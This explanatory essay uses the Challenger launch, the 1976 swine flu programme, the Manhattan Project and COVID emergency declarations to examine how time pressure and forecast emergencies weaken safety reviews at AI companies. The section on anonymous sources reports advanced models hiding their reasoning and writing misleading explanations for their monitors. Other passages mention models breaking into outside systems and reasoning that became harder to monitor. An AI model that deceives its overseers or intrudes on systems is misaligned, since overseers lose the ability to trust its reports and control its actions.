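*Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)* (2012), by Shaul Shalvi, Ori Eldar and Yoella Bereby-Meyer, tested whether time pressure makes people lie more. Participants rolled a die privately and reported the number, earning more money for higher numbers. Honest reports average 3.5, so researchers can tell that a group is lying without knowing who lied. In one experiment, about 70 people rolled once. Those who had to answer within eight seconds reported an average of about 4.4, while those without a time limit reported about 3.4. In another experiment, people rolled three times but were supposed to report only the first roll, which made it easier to excuse reporting a better one. Both groups seemed to lie, and the hurried group seemed to lie more.

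In 2020, Ine Van der Cruyssen and colleagues reported repeating the single-roll experiment twice, with many more participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. Neither attempt found that time pressure increased lying.

In 2019, Nils Köbis and colleagues, including Shalvi, pooled 73 comparisons, with about 12,700 people, in which researchers had pushed some participants to rely on intuition, for example by hurrying them. When the victim was abstract, such as the researchers' budget, this raised the odds of lying by about 46%. If 30% of people would otherwise lie, about 39% would lie when pushed this way. The push had no significant effect when a lie would hurt a specific person. Results varied widely between studies.

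Hurry does not simply make people selfish, either. In 2017, researchers at 21 laboratories found that time pressure made almost no overall difference to how much people gave to a shared pot of money.

These experiments lasted minutes, and the participants were mostly students or strangers playing for small sums. Staff at an AI company make decisions over days or weeks, with colleagues who can correct them. The experiments make it plausible that a decent person in a hurry will sometimes fail to act on a problem, especially when others seem to depend on them. They don't measure how much a shorter schedule harms a safety review, and records of real decisions are better evidence for that.

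### The Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold makes rubber stiff, and on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, gas had leaked past some of the seals. The forecast for Challenger's launch was below freezing, so the engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F.

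Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the Thiokol engineers' evidence that cold worsened gas leaks in the boosters. During a teleconference, he pointed out that gas had also leaked on a warm day and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer. One of them, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

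NASA required contractors to show that their equipment was ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that investigated the accident that this requirement had been reversed, and that it was "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Lund testified that they had tried and failed to prove that the boosters would not work.

When the evidence is unclear, the decision depends on where the burden of proof lies. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any chance of disaster between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5. Managers have to wait if they may launch only after someone shows that the chance is below 1 in 100, but they can go ahead if they may launch unless someone shows that it is above 1 in 10. Anthropic kept the burden on showing that a model is safe in May 2025, when it added safeguards against biological weapons without having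 shown that its models needed them.

Hurry also made it harder for the engineers to meet their new burden of proof. They had only part of a day to prepare their charts, which concentrated on flights with damaged seals. The commission later included the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had suffered O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the data, but it is still a much stronger argument than the one the engineers made that night.

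Mulloy had a reasonable complaint. Thiokol had approved earlier flights despite knowing about the damage, and it was now proposing a new temperature limit hours before a launch. But a surprise like that is a good reason to wait a day or two for warmer weather.

The pressure here came from the schedule, not from a declared emergency. NASA had already postponed the flight several times and was trying to fly far more often than before. Nobody argued that another delay would lead to deaths. Emergency framing adds that argument, so it seems likely to put at least as much pressure on people who object.

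The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the earlier approvals in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The original design did not allow for hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, engineers studied the damage, calculated that the seals still had a margin of safety, and approved the next flight. That flight returned safely, so they began to treat this amount of damage as normal. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted and repeated the process. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance."

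In her account, the managers followed NASA's procedures and believed the risk was acceptable, but years of pressure to keep flying had shaped what they considered acceptable. If she is right, replacing a few managers would not have solved the problem.

In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. Foam had struck its wing during launch, as it had struck other shuttles without disaster. Engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The investigators found that the engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

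### Staff accounts from autumn 2026

David Robinson has criticized OpenAI for something similar to the normalization of deviance. He worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its frontier safety framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Explaining his resignation in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He objected to its habit of releasing systems and improving the safeguards when problems appear, which he wrote "guarantees periodic failures," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

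Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and layers of backup. He also called his former colleagues smart people who "try to make good choices," Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Vaughan had a similar view of the engineers and managers at NASA.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." Constantin reported an example from that same week, when OpenAI shelved a planned launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Robinson worked on the launches, so his description of the pace is first-hand. His view that OpenAI took too little care is a judgment, though an informed one. It concerns product launches, so it is better evidence of commercial hurry than of rules loosened because of short timelines.

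Jacob Coxon's criticism of Anthropic comes closer to emergency framing, because he described staff whose fear of dangerous AI had become a reason to build it quickly. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in early September, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly," according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He said Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

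Coxon had heard his colleagues discuss these things, which makes him a useful witness to how they justified their work. His claim that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized" the stakes is less reliable, since he could only infer what they felt. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work.

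Two people still working at Anthropic supported much of what he said. Evan Hubinger wrote that the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its research teams, said in a personal capacity that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Executives at both companies have answered such criticism by denying that safety and capability inherently conflict. According to Nolan's summary, they say more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time, although their failures can be more serious.

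Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. He also thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. NASA's managers, by contrast, treated each safe return as evidence that the seals had a safety margin.

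### The three researchers OpenAI fired

On October 1, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Its investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

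A week later they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026), a letter to the company's safety committees. They denied leaking information to the press, and said that to their knowledge they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also gave an account of the reasons or of the conduct in question:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation. He said in a social media post that OpenAI had told him aloud, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
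- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

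OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can have a legitimate reason to fire someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person is also an inconvenient critic.

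Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, said that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. But he thought the kind of information they had allegedly mishandled mattered a great deal, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time." When a company writes rules during a crisis, an employee may not know whether a conversation is allowed, and the company can later decide that it was not. Cautious employees will then say less, even if nobody intends to silence them.

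The letter says that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The three were well placed to hear this from friends, but they no longer worked at OpenAI and had an obvious interest in the claim. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, but in November it named METR as one of four outside groups that would assess its work from inside the company.

### The anonymous sources

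In late November, Mills reported on debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen people familiar with them. These sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

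Those last claims describe behavior that somebody could observe and record, so they are the most valuable part of the article. Other claims are opinions, such as several employees' feeling that executives were out of touch with the danger. Anonymity protects people who could lose their jobs, but it prevents readers from knowing which sources saw the tests and which only heard about them.

OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us," and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. In their replies to Mills, neither company said its employees were wrong about the risks.

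### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, because those who think the company is doing well have little reason to say so publicly. The number of resignations is also a poor guide to how many employees agree. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried and 5% of those 100 quit publicly, outsiders see five resignations. They would also see five at a company of the same size where 500 are worried but only 1% of those quit publicly, perhaps because they have more to lose.

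The people who remain are also a selected sample, because some of the most worried have left and others never applied. Those who stay may own shares or fear dismissal, especially where whistleblowers have little legal protection.

Money is a common reason to distrust critics. After Robinson resigned, some people online demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Disclosure is a good idea, partly because it could support the critic. Someone who attacks the company before it goes public while still owning many shares is risking much more of their own money than someone who has already sold them.

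Complaints about priorities also predate the rapid progress of 2026. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned and wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions," according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Neither of them mentioned a shortage of time in these remarks. The belief that transformative AI is very close may have worsened a commercial problem that already existed.

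### Alarm as a reason for caution

The same belief leads many employees to demand stricter rules. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people working at leading AI companies, including senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Because they could speak up without resigning, they represent a broader group than those who quit, although signatories are also self-selected. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

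Marks said that at AI companies, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If so, fear of AI does not by itself make people careless. Hurry may explain the carelessness. The seminary students helped least when an assistant had told them they were late, and a company's leaders have a lot of control over how late its staff feel.

Alarm led OpenAI and Anthropic each to pause some training while they investigated their models' break-ins, but it did not stop the race to build more powerful models. Nolan also reported that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

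### Leaving or staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, wrote that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He also quoted Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at AI companies, in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

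Bengio has an interest in the matter, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and he says in his letter that it needs people like those he is addressing. But he is asking them to continue their safety research elsewhere, not to give it up.

He concedes there are "real reasons" to stay, because employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. Korbak, for example, had investigated why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which an outsider could hardly have done without OpenAI's cooperation. Departures also change who is left. If 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried and 100 of them leave, the worried share falls from 30% to about 22%, and it may fall further if their replacements are less concerned.

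Leaving can have a larger effect if the public listens. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. But few resignations have nearly that much effect. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that Coxon happened to leave when a series of breakthroughs and incidents had already made people uneasy. Earlier warnings had mostly faded within the AI community. The next person to resign can't count on getting as much attention as Coxon did, especially if resignations become routine.

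Whether an employee should stay or leave depends on what they can change from inside. Roger Boisjoly knew more about the O-rings on Challenger's boosters than almost anyone and objected before the launch, but his managers were free to overrule him. An employee deciding whether to stay could ask when an objection from someone in a similar job last delayed a launch, and whether that person still works there.

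## Emergencies that rest on a forecast, and exceptions that outlast them

Before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly could point to seals that hot gas had already damaged. When an AI company shortens a safety review because of something it expects to happen, an employee who objects may have to argue against that prediction, and nobody can show that a prediction is wrong until its date has passed.

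During an epidemic, officials can count cases and deaths every week. The counts show whether the danger is growing, and if they fall for long enough, officials have a reason to lift emergency measures. When an emergency rests on a forecast, there is much less to count. The difference is one of degree, since governments in early 2020 acted partly on projected deaths, and some dangers from AI have already appeared, including the break-ins of 2026. But the event that many people with short timelines fear most, the arrival of a superintelligence that nobody can control, has not happened.

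### The swine flu program of 1976

In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic that never came. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next administration's health secretary, Joseph Califano, reconstructs the decisions from official files and interviews.

That January, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill. One refused to go to hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On February 12 the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught swine flu. Investigators eventually identified 13 cases and estimated from blood samples that the virus had infected as many as 500 recruits. They found no sign of it spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

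Experts had reasons to worry. The virus had evidently passed from person to person, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it. It resembled the virus experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Leading specialists believed that a pandemic followed whenever the flu virus's surface proteins changed this much, though they had good records of only three pandemics.

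Over the next two weeks, officials described the danger in increasingly definite terms.

| Date in 1976 | Who | How they described the danger |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Most of the CDC's expert advisers, privately | A 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
| March 13 | David Sencer, the CDC's director, in a memo | "A strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| March 15 | David Mathews, the health secretary, in a note to the budget director | Projections "that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
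| March 24 | President Gerald Ford, in public | "A very real possibility" of an epidemic, of unknown severity |

The advisers did not compare their numbers at the March 10 meeting. They gave the numbers to Neustadt and Fineberg later, when they knew that no pandemic had come, so they may have remembered being more doubtful than they were. Mathews's note also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and how deadly it would be. If the virus had a 10% chance of spreading, and a 10% chance of then being as deadly as the 1918 flu, the chance of a pandemic that deadly was only 1%.

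Sencer's memo also presented vaccine production and mass vaccination as a single choice, "go or no go." Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and needed to know within about two weeks whether to buy more, but that deadline applied only to production.

One of the advisers, Russell Alexander, had wanted to keep the decisions apart. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies. According to a *New York Times* reporter who attended the March 10 meeting, Alexander asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

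Sencer's staff had already considered and rejected storing the vaccine. Vaccinated people needed about two weeks to become immune, but flu developed within days of infection and air travelers could carry it across the country. Another official warned how it would look if people died after the government had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator."

By the time the memo reached the White House, Ford's aides thought he could hardly refuse. One recalled thinking that the memo would leak if he did, and called it "a gun to our head." Ford tried to test the advice on March 24 by assembling a group of well-known scientists, asking for a show of hands, and offering to hear doubts in private. Every hand went up, though one expert later regretted not speaking against vaccinating people before the threat was certain. Alexander was not there, because nobody had proposed inviting him. Ford announced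 the program that afternoon and asked Congress for $135 million.

Vaccination did not begin until October 1, after disputes over children's doses and who would pay if the vaccine hurt someone. On October 11, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections. Nine states suspended vaccination, although laboratory tests cleared the vaccine. Most soon resumed, and by mid-December more than 40 million civilians had received it. During that time, doctors found one human case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

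In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The state's immunization officer, Denton Peterson, called the CDC, but a doctor there showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of the syndrome after flu vaccination. More cases followed in Minnesota and other states, and on December 16 Ford agreed to suspend the program, which never restarted on a large scale.

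Early figures suggested that vaccination had made the syndrome about 11 times more likely. The risk was still about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death about 1 in 2 million. Those rates imply roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. A serious pandemic would have killed many times that number, so the program was not absurd in March. By the autumn the case for it was much weaker, but the government had never said what evidence would lead it to stop the program.

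### Making the vaccine and waiting

A rough calculation shows when waiting would have been better. Suppose that vaccinating 200 million people causes 100 deaths, which matches the later estimate, and would prevent 10,000 deaths if a pandemic came. Suppose also that vaccinating only after the virus had begun to spread would save 30% fewer people. The last two numbers are invented. If *p* is the chance of a pandemic, vaccinating at once costs 100 deaths whatever happens, while waiting costs an average of

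*p* × (100 + 0.30 × 10,000) = 3,100*p* deaths.

| Chance of a pandemic | Deaths if everyone is vaccinated at once | Average deaths if the government makes the vaccine and waits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 620 |
| 5% | 100 | 155 |
| 2% | 100 | 62 |

On these numbers, the government should vaccinate at once if the chance is above about 3%, and wait if it is lower. The advisers' private estimates fell on both sides of 3%, so comparing them on March 10 might have revealed a real disagreement. In March nobody could have included deaths from the vaccine in this calculation. But by October the world had gone seven months without another outbreak, including a winter in the Southern Hemisphere, and anyone repeating the calculation would have used a much lower chance.

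In *Reflections*, the study's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer could have asked for the vaccine at once but made vaccination depend on a trigger everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. An automatic trigger would also have addressed his fear that a hostile budget office or a president seeking election might block the next step. They wanted officials to write down their assumptions and answer a fuller version of Alexander's question: "What evidence on which things, when and why, would make us change" course?

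GAO made a similar recommendation in 1977, that the health department set points for formal reconsideration whenever it had to act on very limited evidence. Sencer replied that officials had reconsidered the program three times, in June, July and December. But in the summer Ford had no stated assumptions to check. As long as his advisers told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, he had no grounds for changing his mind.

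Speed remains the best argument against waiting. Some skeptics later said that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if swine flu had reappeared, which would have been too slow for the first cities affected. But the early commitment saved less time than Sencer hoped. Many states doubted the threat, and some were still unprepared six months after Ford's announcement. The forecast alone did not get the liability law through Congress, which passed it in a week only after an outbreak of a mysterious pneumonia, later named Legionnaires' disease, had frightened people.

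An AI company could split a decision in the same way. Suppose it expects criminals to obtain a powerful hacking model within a year, and thinks it may then have to give its own model to hospitals and power companies quickly so they can find their security weaknesses before the criminals do.

| Stage | Flu vaccine | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | Make and test the vaccine, and plan the clinics | Design a faster review, train extra reviewers, and agree who would get the model first |
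| Wait for | A second outbreak of a stated size | An outside group's finding that attackers are using a comparable model |
| Then act | Vaccinate | Release the model to defenders after the faster review |
| Reconsider | When side effects appear or the flu season ends | When the faster review misses a serious flaw or a set period ends |

The company would keep its ordinary review until the second stage was over. If the attackers never appeared, it would have spent money on preparation but would not have released a less thoroughly tested model.

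Unlike vaccine in a refrigerator, a powerful model can cause harm before its release, if thieves copy it or staff give it access to other systems. A company that trains such a model and holds it in reserve has therefore already taken part of the risk. For the most dangerous models, it would have to prepare the security and tests first, then wait for evidence before it began training.

### The German bomb and Joseph Rotblat

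The swine flu program ended within weeks of the first reports of paralysis, but the Manhattan Project continued after many of its scientists had lost their original reason for joining.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He soon suspected that it would not, reasoning that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to be quicker. But he stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut," as quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life. Such a forecast is hard to give up because ordinary evidence makes the danger seem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

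In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled learning towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, almost seven months before the first atomic test.

Other scientists who had come because of Germany most often told Rotblat that they stayed because they were curious whether their calculations would prove right. Some argued that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

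The argument about Japan was serious, since that war was still killing people, but it was a different argument. Nobody in Japan was close to building an atomic bomb, so the race that had justified the hurry was over. Someone could reasonably have decided to continue for the new reason, but the project never required its scientists to make that decision before carrying on.

Secrecy made a wider reconsideration less likely. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos confronted Rotblat's superior with a file accusing Rotblat of spying. After Rotblat refuted its details, the chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He was the only person to leave because the German threat had gone, but his colleagues did not hear that reason from him.

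Rotblat was writing four decades later and admitted that he could not vouch for the exact words of some conversations. In one of them, at a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, reportedly said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. If Groves meant it, the people in charge had another reason to build the bomb long before the threat of a German one disappeared.

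### COVID-19 declarations that outlived the emergency

A declared emergency is supposed to keep exceptions from outlasting it, because someone has to end or renew it. In the United States, this safeguard worked slowly for COVID-19. The health secretary's public health emergency ended on May 11, 2023, but separate declarations continued to allow the use of unapproved products and to protect their makers and suppliers from liability.

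| Measure | What it does | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency | Unlocked a range of temporary powers | May 11, 2023 |
| Emergency use declarations for tests, respirators and other devices | Allow the use of devices without ordinary approval | December 26, 2026 |
| Emergency use declaration for drugs and biological products | Allows the use of medicines without ordinary approval | June 29, 2027 |
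| Liability declaration | Protects those who make, supply or give COVID-19 products from most lawsuits | December 31, 2029 |

On June 29, 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, decided to end the emergency use declarations. The FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* lists the delay before the declaration lapses for drugs, and its *FAQs on Testing for SARS-CoV-2* lists the delay for devices. According to Respiratory Therapy, his department, Health and Human Services (HHS), said that people relied less on emergency products than before and that the delays would allow an orderly transition. Some delay is justified because Paxlovid, an antiviral drug, has full approval for certain adults but only an emergency authorization for adolescents, who could lose access if the authorization ended overnight.

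These declarations lasted so long partly because their legal basis had changed. In March 2023, two months before the public health emergency ended, the health secretary amended the finding behind them to cover "a significant potential for" an emergency as well as an actual one, according to the FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability* (2026). The government had first justified the exception by an observed emergency, then kept it on the basis of a forecast.

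The same happened with the liability shield. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, the health secretary can grant it for a present emergency or for a "credible risk" of a future one. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) cited the risk of a future emergency to extend the shield by five years, to the end of 2029. Kyrylenko (2026) noted in *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* that Kennedy left the shield in place when he ended the other declarations.

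HHS said it extended the declaration because COVID-19 was still causing serious illness and the country needed to develop and store vaccines and treatments for another bad outbreak. It also noted that the declaration overrides state laws that would stop pharmacists from giving certain vaccines and tests, and that nearly 90% of Americans live within five miles of a pharmacy. The 1976 swine flu program supports part of this case, because insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers until Congress intervened.

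The shield can keep people injured by a product from suing for negligence. Trial's *Restoring Remedies for Serious Vaccine Injuries* (2026) points out that the shield would protect someone who gave a COVID-19 vaccine negligently as late as December 2029. The example is accurate, though *Trial* is a magazine for lawyers who represent injured people and would gain from more lawsuits. The shield also covers treatments other than vaccines. In the Second Circuit's *Waters v. Kory* (2026), a doctor had prescribed a steroid for COVID-19 without the medicines that reduce its side effects, and the patient died. The court ruled in August that the law barred the estate's claims for negligence and lack of informed consent.

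Some exceptions never depended on a current emergency. HHS has extended a similar shield for anthrax products to the end of 2027 because an attack remains possible. Exceptions can also widen. In 2013 the health secretary found that one strain of bird flu might cause an emergency, and HHS's *Declaration of Emergency Pursuant to the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (2024) expanded that finding to all influenza A viruses with pandemic potential.

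Preparing for anthrax every year can be reasonable, and each of these exceptions has a defined scope and an official who must publicly justify it. But the law lets that official renew a forecast whenever the danger seems credible, and a germ that exists will nearly always be a credible danger.

Emergency measures can also weaken the response to later emergencies. Stein (2026), in *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks*, reported that some parts of the United States had reduced the powers of their health authorities after criticism of pandemic lockdowns, school closures and mandates. Officials there may have fewer options in the next real emergency.

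### A forecast that never expires

An AI company's exception could last even longer, because the company does not need a law or a health secretary to renew it. Suppose powerful AI has a one in five chance of arriving in any given year. Each January until it arrives, the chance of its arriving within two years is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If the company uses shorter reviews whenever that figure is above 30%, the exception will stay in force until powerful AI arrives. The exception has about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) of lasting at least five years.

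Nobody in this example has made a mistake or acted in bad faith. A forecaster who learns from the delay will lower the estimate, but perhaps only slowly. Someone who at first thinks the yearly chance of arrival is equally likely to be 20% or 5% would put the chance of arrival within two years at about 23%. After five years without it, they would still put the chance for the next two years at about 18%.

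New evidence usually arrives during those years, and it can be a legitimate reason to renew an exception. In 2026, for example, forecasters moved their dates earlier because progress had sped up. Renewal is a problem when a company's only reason is that the old forecast has not yet been proved wrong. Anthropic went further when it dropped its general promise to pause, because its reason was a situation that had not yet arisen.

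A company can answer Alexander's question before it relaxes a rule. For example, if it shortens its reviews because it expects automated researchers during 2027, it could commit to restoring the longer reviews on January 1, 2028 if those researchers haven't arrived. It could also name a sign that would end the exception sooner, such as two quarters in which progress falls back to its old rate. Under either condition, the company could still expect powerful AI in 2029, but it would have to justify the shorter reviews again.

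People who hold short timelines have a strong reply, because a late forecast may still be right. A virus that came from pigs caused a pandemic in 2009, so someone who had stopped worrying about swine flu after 1976 would have been wrong to. Waiting for proof can also be fatal, since the first unmistakable evidence that a company has lost control of an AI system might be the disaster itself. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse similarly write that "some solutions need to be started well in advance."

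This is a good argument for acting before there is proof. Flu surveillance and vaccine research were worth continuing through the 33 years before 2009, and research on controlling AI may be worth funding even if powerful systems come late. The argument is much weaker as a reason to suspend safety checks for a long time. Nobody would have wanted a hurried national vaccination campaign every autumn of those 33 years. If a company drops a check because of a forecast, then the later the forecast runs, the more the company will release without that check, even though it has had more time to do it properly.

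The reply also doesn't show that every precaution is safe. The swine flu vaccine was a precaution, and it paralyzed some people. Before acting on a forecast, officials or executives need to consider what the action will do if the danger doesn't arrive on schedule, which is the more likely case.

### What a forecast can push aside

A forecast emergency can also take attention from other public questions. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this criticism of predictions about superintelligence in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that once people treat superintelligence as inevitable, the debate narrows to how to align it with human values, and citizens no longer get to ask which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what limits.

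Loi and colleagues direct much of their criticism at longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. On this view, if a disaster would prevent trillions of future lives, even a 1% chance of it outweighs almost any harm to people alive today, including violations of their rights. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are personal judgments about events without precedent, unlike the measured frequency of a coin landing heads. They add that the method gives more weight to dangers with a short, easily modeled chain of causes. Violations of rights could also lead to disaster, by eroding democracy until governments could no longer cooperate against a serious threat, but that path is harder to model.

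They also think the focus on distant disaster suits AI companies. A company can fund research on superintelligence and appear responsible while avoiding questions about its energy use, its treatment of workers or the discrimination its products cause.

Later events have weakened part of this criticism. When Loi and colleagues wrote in September 2025, they could call the most serious dangers speculative and contrast them with concrete harms. A year later, AI models had broken into other organizations' systems, which was both a concrete harm and the kind of event that people worried about loss of control had predicted. Concern about short timelines also doesn't require longtermism, because someone who cares only about people alive today has plenty of reason to worry about a disaster within ten years.

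The point about displacement is harder to dismiss, though the evidence for it is limited. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but that figure doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to other public questions. The swine flu program is a clearer example. In March 1976, before Ford had heard the proposal, CDC staff saw that vaccinating everyone might force them to interrupt "a hell of a lot of work on other diseases," which were already making people ill.

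## Safeguards that held in medical emergencies

In 2020 the FDA decided what evidence it would require before allowing public vaccination against COVID-19, and it did so before any large trial of a vaccine had results. The White House objected, but the FDA kept its requirement. In 1976, by contrast, President Ford's advisers never told him what evidence should make him stop vaccinating people against swine flu.

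### The vaccine standard of October 2020

FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn told the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that in the summer of 2020 the agency decided companies should watch their volunteers for side effects for 60 days before seeking an emergency use authorization. He said the agency chose this period after reviewing published studies and its own experience of when harmful effects appear. FDA staff informally told the manufacturers about the 60-day period while the companies were still setting up their large trials.

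Under the written guidance, a company had to follow at least half of its volunteers for at least two months after the final dose. The FDA also asked for at least five severe cases of COVID-19 among volunteers who received the placebo, according to GBH's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). With fewer cases, regulators would have struggled to tell whether a vaccine prevented serious illness or made it worse, as an experimental vaccine against another virus did in the 1960s.

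The requirement for two months of follow-up ruled out a vaccine before the presidential election on November 3. Pfizer's trial began on July 27 and gave its two doses three weeks apart. To apply by election day, Pfizer would have had to give half its volunteers their first dose by August 14, less than three weeks after the trial began, and their second by about September 4.

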